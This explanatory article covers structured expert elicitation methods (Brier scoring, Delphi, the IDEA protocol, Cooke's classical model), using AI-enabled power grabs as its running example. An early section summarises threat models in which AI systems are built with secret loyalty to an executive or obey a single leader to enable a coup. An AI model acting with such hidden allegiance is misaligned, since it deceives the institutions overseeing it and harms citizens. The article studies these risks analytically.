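# Structured expert elicitation for unprecedented political catastrophes

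## What experts are asked, and how a probability is scored

Structured expert elicitation is a family of procedures for obtaining probability judgments from specialists when data are missing. The organisers pick a panel, ask it precisely worded questions, collect the answers as numbers and combine them by a rule. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes it as seeking carefully reasoned judgments from experts about something uncertain in their own field. He also warns against using it as a cheap substitute for research. The method is for decisions that must be made before the research is done.

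Unprecedented political catastrophes are political events that would do severe and lasting harm but have never happened. They are about the hardest case for structured expert elicitation, because nobody on the panel has studied one and there are no records of past cases.

### The AI-enabled power grab

An AI-enabled power grab is the seizure or entrenchment of illegitimate control of a state, by one person or a small group, by means of advanced AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, set out the idea at length under the name "AI-enabled coup". They expect the attempt to come most likely from heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies, and they have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They name three risk factors:

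- Singular loyalty: leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person.
- Secret loyalty: someone who controls AI development, most plausibly a company executive, could build systems that appear to serve an army or a ministry while working for that executive.
- Exclusive access: a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gather power until a coup is within reach.

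A power grab is narrower than AI-enabled power concentration, a term Hadshar later used in the forum post *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*. The wider term covers any process by which AI lets a small group amass huge unchecked power over everyone else, with or without a coup. An expert could sensibly give the two very different probabilities.

No AI-enabled power grab has happened. Ordinary coups have happened often: Davidson and colleagues cite a dataset with more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010. If one assumes about 150 states over those six decades, that is roughly a 2% chance per country per year. This is a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and for most political questions it is a sensible place to start. (It hides a lot of variation. Coups cluster in countries that mix democracy with autocracy, and mature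 democracies have hardly any.)

Every coup in the dataset depended on people's cooperation. In episode 46 of the interview podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of military coups, in which soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince each officer that all the others have already gone along. This is how ten soldiers could carry out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The new rulers then need the rest of society to keep working for them, and Davidson mentioned another Ghanaian case, in which a military regime had to hand back power because so many people were dissatisfied with how it governed. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of reluctant officers before the coup and of reluctant civil servants after it. Nobody can tell from a count of past coups how much that changes the odds, so researchers ask experts, and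 some surveys have already published probabilities.

### What the number means

An elicited probability is a number from 0 to 1 that an expert gives, under a set procedure, to express a degree of belief that an event will happen. If an expert gives a probability of 0.05 for a power grab in some country by 2040, this can be read as finding it exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 5 red and 95 white balls. Two experts with the same information can give 0.05 and 0.20 without either making an arithmetic mistake. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, accepts that such judgments are subjective and argues that experts should still make them as carefully and scientifically as possible.

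Experts are asked for a numerical probability because a forecast in vague words is hard to prove wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on context. A forecaster who is challenged can also claim that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually.

A numerical probability removes vagueness only if the question is also precise. Each question therefore needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. Writing one is fairly easy for military coups, because power changes hands abruptly and illegally, often with a radio announcement. It is much harder for executive coups, in which a sitting head of state removes the checks on his own power. In the AXRP interview, Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy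 democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. The old legal order ended at some point in between, but observers could reasonably pick different years.

AI makes it even harder to write questions that resolve clearly. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which a head of state wins landslides with AI-designed campaigns, prosecutes opponents selectively, blames a foreign power for a cyberattack he staged himself, takes emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature. A question about the dissolution would resolve clearly, but it would miss a leader who stops one step earlier and leaves the legislature sitting but powerless. The organisers would also have to decide how large a part AI must play for a coup to count as AI-enabled, and the people who know what part it played would have strong reasons to hide it.

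### Calibration and discrimination

Once questions resolve, a forecaster's probabilities can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 20% should happen. Discrimination is how well the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

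Three hypothetical forecasters, Ada, Boris and Carla, each estimate the probability of a coup in each of ten countries over the next year. Coups then occur in two of the countries, both among the five that most observers would have called unstable.

| Forecaster | Five shaky countries (two coups) | Five stable countries (no coups) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20% each | 20% each | 0.16 |
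| Boris | 40% each | 0% each | 0.12 |
| Carla | 80% each | 20% each | 0.22 |

Ada is perfectly calibrated, because two of the ten events she gave a 20% chance happened. But she has no discrimination, meaning her forecasts don't separate the riskier countries from the safer ones, so they wouldn't help anyone decide which embassy to evacuate. Boris is also calibrated, and he knows which countries to worry about. Carla knows as much as Boris about which countries are unstable, but her probabilities are too high.

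Real forecasters can look a lot like Carla. Brier (1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Rain became steadily more frequent as the stated probability rose, so the forecasters could discriminate. But when they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

### The Brier score

The last column of the table holds the measure that Brier proposed in the same paper. Score each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and take the average. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and 1 is the reward for being certain and wrong every time. Boris, for instance, gave 0.4 to two coups that happened, which costs him 0.6² = 0.36 each, and 0.4 to three that did not, at 0.4² = 0.16 each. His five zeros cost nothing. The total is 1.2,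 and dividing by ten gives 0.12. (Brier himself added up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his published scores run from 0 to 2 and one has to halve them to compare them with modern ones.)

The score mixes calibration and discrimination, and a standard formula, which *How to measure metacognition* sets out, separates them again. The Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination. With two coups in ten countries the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Boris pays no penalty and earns a credit of 0.04. Carla earns the same 0.04 but pays 0.10 for her exaggeration, and finishes behind Ada, who knew nothing about individual countries. (Statisticians call the credit "resolution", which has no connection with resolution criteria.)

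Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he worried about forecasters who would study the scoring system harder than the weather. He wanted a score that nobody could improve by writing down something other than what they believed. Squaring the gap achieves this, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose an expert believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*. With probability *p* the event happens and costs (1 − *r*)²; with probability 1 − *p* it does not and costs *r*². The expected score is

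*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The expert cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gives the lowest expected score. An expert who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 30%, 0.25 from reporting 50%, and 0.30 from reporting zero. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) contains the same result as a formal theorem.

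More obvious scoring rules fail the test. *Forecasting* (2020), a long survey of the field, gives the example of the linear score, which equals the probability a forecaster assigned to whatever happened. This rule trains people to exaggerate, because someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects to score 0.58 by reporting 30% and 0.70 by reporting zero.

The guarantee has limits, some of which matter a good deal for rare catastrophes. A contestant who cares only about finishing first may do better with a bold forecast than with an honest one, a problem that *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) raises about ranked tournaments. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. An expert who believes 1% and reports 0.1% understates the risk tenfold, but this worsens the expected score by less than 1%. The logarithmic score is the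 negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and under it the same understatement raises the expected penalty by about a quarter. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier and logarithmic scores respectively.

Most importantly, the incentive works only on people who expect someone to score them, and an expert who gives a probability for a power grab by 2100 can be fairly sure that no one will.

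### Two benchmarks

A Brier score of 0.16 means little until it is compared with what a forecaster could score without effort. If a forecaster answers 50% to every question, each forecast is off by 0.5, so the score is 0.25 (0.5 squared) whatever happens.

A slightly less lazy forecaster looks up the base rate *b* and states it every time. A share *b* of the events happen and cost (1 − *b*)² each, and the remaining share 1 − *b* cost *b*² each, so the average is

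*b*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *b*)*b*² = *b*(1 − *b*).

This benchmark is at most 0.25, when *b* is one half, and is far lower for rare events. In the invented example, where the base rate is 20%, it is 0.16, which is Ada's score because she always stated the base rate. Carla's 0.22 is better than the coin-flipper's 0.25 but worse than Ada's score. At 2%, the rough historical coup rate, the benchmark falls to 0.0196. A panel that scored 0.05 on coup forecasts would look very good compared with 0.25, but its score would be more than twice as bad as that of someone who forecast 2% every time.

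The gap between the benchmarks also appears in real data. In *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, one statistical method for predicting whether 31 findings in experimental philosophy would hold up scored 0.193. This was clearly better than 0.25, but very slightly worse than the score from using the overall success rate as the predicted probability for every finding. For this reason, claims that a forecaster "beat chance" usually deserve closer scrutiny, particularly when the events are rare.

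The stricter test is somewhat unfair, since nobody knows the exact base rate in advance. Brier noticed this, but judging by his example, it matters little for common events. It rained on 3 of his 10 sample occasions, so on the modern scale a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 and a constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.22.

The stricter benchmark, *b*(1 − *b*), is not useful for an event that has never happened, because the base rate so far is zero, which makes the benchmark zero too. A forecaster who has answered "0%" every year has a perfect score of 0 and will keep it until the event happens, while one who has answered "1%" every year has a score of 0.0001. Another year without a power grab is almost no evidence about which of them is right.

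### Better judgments, and judgments about this

Evidence about elicited probabilities of a power grab therefore has to come from questions that have already resolved, and there is plenty of it. From 2011, for example, the US intelligence community sponsored a tournament in which research teams competed on cumulative Brier scores over more than 200 questions. Tetlock and colleagues recount that these ranged from oil prices to leadership turnover in Russia and Zimbabwe.

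Such evidence bears on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a procedure improves judgments in general, so that panels that follow it get better Brier scores than panels that do not, or than a forecast of the base rate. Researchers can settle this by experiment, at least for the kinds of event they can score.

The other question is whether the improvement carries over to an event with no precedent. The optimistic view is that good forecasting consists largely of habits, such as looking up base rates and avoiding overconfidence, that a forecaster can apply to any subject. The pessimistic view is that these habits help only when there is relevant knowledge to apply them to. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the paper behind his talk, Morgan separates topics that some experts know enough about to make predictive judgments from topics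 that no one does. If AI-enabled power grabs are a topic of the second kind, a better procedure would still produce tidier numbers, and perhaps closer agreement among the panel, but the answer would be no more accurate.

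## Delphi panels and the IDEA protocol: procedure and experimental tests

Delphi is a survey conducted in rounds. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and often its reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank set up to advise the US Air Force, developed it around 1950. Their first published experiment concerned a catastrophe without precedent, the atomic bombing of American industry. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the experiment after about a decade of secrecy.

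The panel had seven members: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. As FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* recounts, they received production figures and target locations. They then estimated how many 20-kiloton bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut US munitions output to a quarter. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, a hundredfold difference. After five rounds the difference was about twofold, with answers between 167 and 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

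The experiment showed that the procedure can bring experts close to agreement. It could not show whether their estimates were accurate, because nobody ever learned the true number. A panel on AI-enabled power grabs would have the same limitation.

### The steps and what each is for

The organisers begin by choosing a panel. Several experts are likely to be more accurate than one, even if they never interact. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, notes that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, and usually closer than more than half. In his data, the average error was still falling at 29 members, the largest group he had. But adding members only reduces errors that differ from person to person. A panel recruited entirely from AI companies, or entirely from scholars of military coups, could share a blind spot. So could a very large panel, such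 as the 272 experts in a Delphi on AI risk.

Each expert then reads the background material and answers alone. Anonymity keeps dominant members from swaying the group. Dalkey observed that whoever talks most in a meeting has a large influence on the group's opinion, though how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, adds that meetings generate enthusiasm, which makes people optimistic and overconfident. Anonymity also makes it easier for experts to revise their answers later, since they don't have to do it in public.

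Next the organisers send back a summary, usually the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. They control what goes into it, so they can leave out what Dalkey called noise, which is talk that sounds relevant but mostly serves the interests of the speaker or the group. Many organisers also pass on reasons. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) described a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invited anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. This lets the panel hear from outliers, who may know something the others don't. But it also makes dissent more work than agreement, because a respondent near the median can repeat the same number without explaining it.

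The experts may then revise their answers, and the organisers take the median of the last round as the group's answer, which no one has to endorse. This should weaken the pressure to conform, because a dissenter's answer counts towards the median even if it persuades no one. In *Delphi*, Dalkey accordingly treats some remaining disagreement as normal.

The organisers also need a rule for when to stop. Dalkey (1968) found in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that most convergence happens between the first two rounds. In a four-round experiment he reported in 1969, answers were most accurate in round two and then got worse. Two or three rounds are therefore probably enough. Fixing the number beforehand, or stopping once answers no longer change, is safer than continuing until the panel agrees, which would make a panel with good reasons to disagree keep going until somebody gave in.

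### Experiments against meetings and plain averages

Dalkey's team tested the procedure on students, mostly from UCLA, with almanac questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses, which the researchers could score. In one experiment, ten graduate students in two groups of five answered 20 questions, each group taking half by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's consensus on 7. This is weak evidence for the questionnaire, since it would be closer on at least 13 of 20 questions about 13% of the time even if the two methods were equally accurate.

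The effect of feedback is clearer. Between rounds one and two, the group median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and did not change on 80. So when the median changed, it improved 64% of the time. But the improvements were mostly small, and much smaller than the narrowing of the spread.

A 1966 dissertation by Campbell, which Dalkey cited in support, had a far more lopsided result. Graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators, and the Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 and less accurate on 2. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a very critical review that RAND itself published, objected that the test was unfair to the comparison groups, which had no leader, had a fixed time for each indicator, and had to state individual estimates openly in every round. The 16 indicators were also partly correlated, so they weren't 16 independent tests. Sackman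 also cited an experiment by Farquhar in which face-to-face groups did substantially better than Delphi groups at a software estimation task.

A quarter of a century later, Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted up the published comparisons:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups (individual answers combined without any interaction) | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
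| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

They found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured procedures. The top row is more useful to someone planning a panel, because averaging first answers takes almost no effort, and the extra rounds are worthwhile only if they improve on that average. The counts don't show how large the wins were, though. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, also reports that there were few validation studies and that these often left out the relevant conditions.

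Graefe and Armstrong (2011) compared four methods, with 227 participants and ten factual questions that called for percentages. The methods were face-to-face meetings; Delphi; nominal groups, whose members write down estimates alone before discussing them; and prediction markets, where the price of a contract serves as the group's estimate. Overall, the methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi matched the face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two, while the markets never beat the meetings and did worse on three. Delphi was also more accurate than a plain average of the participants' earlier estimates.

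Delphi therefore seems to give a modest improvement over averaging, and perhaps over an ordinary meeting. But the test questions were mostly about facts somebody could look up, or economic series with plenty of past data.

### Agreement without accuracy

Sackman's central objection was that Delphi panels converge because people conform. He argued that the organisers in effect tell respondents the "correct" answer by showing them the median, and that anyone who holds out threatens the whole panel with another tedious round.

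Sackman's best evidence came from an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif in the 1930s. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light appears to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. When Sherif asked people individually how far the light moved, their answers differed widely. In groups of two or three, where they could hear one another, their answers converged on a common figure within about three sessions, even though the light never moved. Sackman noticed that Delphi panels take about as many rounds to converge, and concluded that the same process could explain both.

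This is a serious problem for a panel on power grabs. Respondents have some relevant knowledge about almanac questions, and pooling it may help. If power grabs are one of Morgan's topics that no one knows enough about, the panel is in the same position as the subjects in Sherif's dark room, whose estimates of how far a light moved converged even though the light was stationary.

Dalkey's report, published five years before Sackman's, already contained a partial reply. It found that "holdouts", who kept their first answer, had been more accurate to begin with than "swingers", who changed theirs. Because of this difference, convergence can improve the group's answer even if the swingers learn only where the group stands and nothing new about the subject. Suppose the truth is 100, the holdouts average 110, and an equal number of swingers average 200, so the group average is 155. If the swingers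 then move halfway towards the group average, their own average drops to 177.5 and the group's drops to about 144, which is closer to the truth.

The group improved somewhat more than this explanation predicts. Dalkey concluded that two forces act on a respondent, a strong pull towards the median and a weaker one towards the truth. He couldn't explain the pull towards the truth. The obvious explanation was that respondents learned from each other's reasons, but when he compared a group that received reasons with one that didn't, the reasons did not improve accuracy.

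The strength of the pull towards the median supports Sackman's position. Dalkey found that, for a given spread of answers, the typical error was larger in round two than in round one. The same level of agreement is therefore better evidence of accuracy before experts have seen each other's answers than afterwards.

Holdouts are also unlikely to be the best informed on every topic. Someone who roughly knows how many telephones Africa had in 1965 has no reason to change their estimate. But a person who won't change their estimate of the probability of a power grab may know more than the others, be stubborn, or have already published a number.

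When probabilities are small, conformity can change a panel's mean estimate even if the median stays the same. Suppose five experts put the chance of a power grab at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%. The median is 2% and the mean is 8.7%. If the last expert sees the median and lowers their estimate to 10%, the median is still 2%, but the mean falls to 4.7%. If the panel reports its mean, one person's change has almost halved the announced risk. Organisers can guard against this by publishing the first-round answers next to the final ones, but Sackman complained that most of them didn't.

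### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi that gives up the aim of consensus and lets the experts talk to each other. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out the sequence:

1. Investigate: a diverse group of experts study the problem independently, and each gives a private first estimate.
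2. Discuss: the experts see the group's estimates and talk about them with a facilitator.
3. Estimate: each expert gives a second estimate, again privately and anonymously.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates by a formula, with equal weights or with weights based on past performance.

Experts use the discussion to share evidence and check whether they all understand the question in the same way. Since final estimates are private, an expert can listen to the others and still disregard their views.

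For quantities, IDEA uses a four-part question. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to draw too narrow a range around it. The organisers use the confidence figures to put different experts' ranges on one scale. Suppose an expert's best guess is 40 coup attempts worldwide over the next decade, with 60% confidence in a range of 20 to 80. To get an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each extreme by 80/60, which gives roughly 13 to 93. This is only a rule of thumb, since it assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the width of the range.

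For the probability of a single event, organisers usually ask only for the low, high and best figures. An expert might put the probability of a power grab between 1% and 15%, with a best guess of 4%. The range helps indicate how firmly the expert holds the 4%, but nobody can check whether it contains the true probability, because they can observe only whether a power grab happens.

Researchers have tested IDEA on politics, which makes the evidence for it more relevant here than the older Delphi experiments. Hanea, Wintle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, used it to predict the outcomes of geopolitical events and found that it performed well compared with both a plain average of probabilities and a prediction market. A follow-up analysis, *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, examined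 the worry about conformity, that experts who have talked to each other are no longer independent and could make similar errors. On the geopolitical questions, the loss of independence was fairly modest, and the gain in group accuracy made up for it.

This evidence answers Sackman better than the almanac questions can, but it still comes from events that resolved within the life of a research project. A diligent participant could find news reports and precedents for them during the "investigate" step. The same is broadly true of a test outside politics. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 participants in eight groups estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and they also reported better judgments.

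### IDEA on a question about AI

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried IDEA on a question with no known answer. They told experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of successfully creating malware for an attack on a large company, and asked how much a language model would raise that chance. They described the model's ability by naming the hardest hacking task it could solve in the Cybench benchmark.

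The researchers invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop; 11 accepted and 7 answered every question. For each of five exercises, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. They thought the models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%. The researchers later had to drop two experts' answers because those experts had misread the question. Clearing up misreadings is one of the main purposes of the discussion, and five minutes was evidently not enough.

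The experts had worked in two groups with the same material. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later calculated in *Scalable Delphi* that the two groups' average estimates were 16.6 percentage points apart, which is more than the effect of 5 to 10 points that the experts attributed to the models of the time. With so few people in each group, the averages evidently depended heavily on who was in which group.

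Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, have since built IDEA into a general method for estimating AI risks, including loss of control. They break a scenario into steps and have experts estimate each one. They don't claim that this works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as labour-market disruption. The method might suit a sudden coup reasonably well, but a leader's gradual removal of checks on their power over ten years looks more like a diffuse risk.

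Because few people know both AI and a given field of risk, the same team also proposes using language models as estimators, once researchers have compared them with human experts.

### Language models as panellists

Language models are already good forecasters, but superforecasters (generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) were still ahead in October 2025 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute. They had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute extrapolated from the trend that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. Such tests need questions that resolve, but a Delphi panel usually meets because its question won't resolve in time.

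Lorenz and Fritz therefore looked for other ways to test a panel of models. In their procedure, five copies of a language model each play a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate with reasons, another copy acts as mediator and summarises the answers without saying who gave them, and the five then revise their estimates. They argue that any trustworthy estimator must do well on similar questions with known answers and must respond sensibly when the evidence changes. They acknowledge that passing both tests wouldn't prove the estimator right about questions whose answers can't be known.

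The researchers took the known answers from three hacking benchmarks. They hid one AI agent's success rate, gave the panel a description of that agent and the other agents' results, and asked for an estimate of the missing rate. The correlation between estimates and true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98 for the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents. The models were clearly using prior information about the agents, because when the researchers withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two.

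The researchers used a single round of answers with no feedback or revision, so these correlations, though impressive, are not evidence for Delphi. The task was also to fill a gap in a table, with ten to two dozen comparable agents to go by. On one benchmark, the largest error was for a hidden agent that had outperformed every agent the panel could see. A panel forecasting a power grab would have no comparable cases to go by.

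The researchers used the full procedure to repeat three studies that had used human experts. On the malware question, GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of the two human groups, much closer than the human groups were to each other. Agreement was worse on long-range questions. Both models gave a median of about 65 mm for how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts' median was 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

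A panel of models may be most useful for finding faults in a question. In a study of ransomware, the models' estimates of ransom payments were far too low. The briefing listed both the share of victims who pay and the amount that paying victims hand over. The models' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, although the question was only about the amount. When the researchers reworded the question and ran it again, most of the gap disappeared. Organisers of a human panel on power grabs could test their draft questions the same way in an afternoon, before they take up any expert's time.

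Agreement among the simulated experts, however, means very little. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and still by 4.4 after feedback. Five personas on the same model are therefore closer to one opinion repeated five times than to a panel of five. Lorenz and Fritz advise users to judge uncertainty from the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, and to put less trust in the final spread.

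## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by calibration questions

Delphi and IDEA organisers have no good way of telling a well-informed holdout from a stubborn one. The classical model addresses this problem by testing the experts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed it in the late 1980s. The experts answer both the target questions, which the panel exists to answer, and calibration questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. Experts who do well on the calibration questions get more weight in the panel's final answer, and those who do badly may get none. The method is named after classical statistics because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and checks it against data.

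Engineers and scientists have used the model to estimate the consequences of nuclear accidents, the sources of food-borne disease and the dangers of the long eruption on Montserrat. The experts can disagree about the subject as long as they agree beforehand on the rule for combining their answers.

### What the experts answer

In the model's usual form, experts estimate quantities by giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. An expert asked how many coup attempts there will be worldwide over the next five years might answer 10, 20 and 45. The expert is giving a 5% chance that the number will be below 10, an even chance that it will be below 20, and a 5% chance that it will be above 45. The range from 10 to 45 is the expert's 90% range.

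Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer calibration questions that ask for predictions about the subject itself, such as a figure in an official report due out next month. They treat questions about past facts in a neighbouring subject as a last resort. Experts shouldn't know the answers, but they should know enough to give a sensible range. The questions should also have the same format as the target questions. When a question concerns the past, a facilitator should be present, in person or by video, because the expert could easily look up the answer. Early guidance was to use eight to ten calibration questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

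### The accuracy score

The three percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals. If an expert's percentiles mean what they should, then over many questions 5% of the true values will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Call these expected shares *p*. The analyst counts how many true values actually fell in each interval and divides by the number of questions, *N*, to get the observed shares *s*. The mismatch between the two is

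*I* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄),

where an empty interval contributes nothing. *I* is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge.

A given mismatch is stronger evidence against an expert if it comes from more questions, so the analyst multiplies *I* by 2*N*. For a perfectly calibrated expert, 2*N*·*I* roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (3 because the fourth share is fixed once the others are known). The accuracy score is the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a higher score is better.

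Four invented experts show how this works with 20 questions, the smallest number on which anyone can score exactly 1:

| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | *I* | 2*N*·*I* | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dara | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Emil | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.31 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| Farah | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| Goran | 1 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 | 8.7 | 0.03 |

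Emil is overconfident, since eight of the 20 true values fell outside his 90% ranges, when only about two should have. Each of the two outer intervals adds 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277 to *I*, and each of the two inner ones adds 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = −0.122, for a total of 0.31. Multiplying by 40 gives 12.4, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly only about 6 times in 1,000. Farah's ranges are too wide, since they contained every true value, but this lowers the score fairly little. Goran's ranges contained 18 of the 20 true values, as they should, but he still scores badly because his medians are nearly always too high.

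Small differences between calibration scores mean very little, especially with few questions. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions, except that one got four medians exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the scoring rule counts an exact hit as falling in the lower interval. Hanea and Nane advise readers to check mainly whether a score is above or below about 0.05.

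Luck also strongly affects scores on short tests. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, compared a perfectly calibrated expert with one about as overconfident as Emil, whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher score 24% of the time with five questions and 14% of the time with ten.

Most experts do badly on calibration questions. Hanea and Nane plotted the scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006, and 73% were below 0.05. This is a good reason to test experts before asking them about a power grab, although it doesn't show that weighting them unequally is the right remedy.

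### The information score and the weights

An expert could get a decent accuracy score by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the span from the panel's lowest 5th percentile to its highest 95th percentile, stretches it if necessary to include the true value, and adds 10% at each end. The information score measures how far the expert's probabilities differ from an even spread over this span. The score for one question is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the expert's four intervals, where *p* is the interval's probability and *r* is the fraction of the span it takes up. The analyst averages this score over all the questions.

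Suppose the span runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, gets roughly double that, 1.15. An answer of 15, 17 and 75 also gets 1.15, despite its much wider range, because it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information, or zero if accuracy is below a cut-off. Suppose Dara, Emil, Farah and Goran have information scores of 1, 2, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying these by their accuracy scores gives 1, 0.012, 0.12 and 0.03, so without a cut-off Dara would get 86% of the weight, Farah 10%, Goran 3% and Emil 1%. With an accuracy cut-off of 0.05, Emil and Goran drop out, and Dara gets 89% and Farah 11%. Emil is excluded even though his ranges are the most informative. In practice, accuracy scores within one panel often differ by a factor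 of 10,000 or more, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of about ten, so accuracy mostly determines the weights.

The standard software can set the cut-off for the analyst. It tries each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off, takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions, scores the result on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the version that scores best. Using the product together with a cut-off rewards honest answers in the long run, as the Brier score does for single probabilities.

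One expert received all the weight in 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Hanea and Nane reply that an expert with zero weight still matters, because everyone's answers help to set the span. In a study of ice sheets, removing an expert who had zero weight cut the panel's accuracy score from 0.7 to 0.3. Even so, a government that commissioned a panel of 15 on power grabs might not expect its answer to come from one person.

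### Does weighting beat a plain average?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights scored higher on the product of accuracy and information in all but one study, typically by a ratio of 3.4 to 1. But this was an in-sample test, which favors performance weights because the analysts scored them on the same questions they had used to set them.

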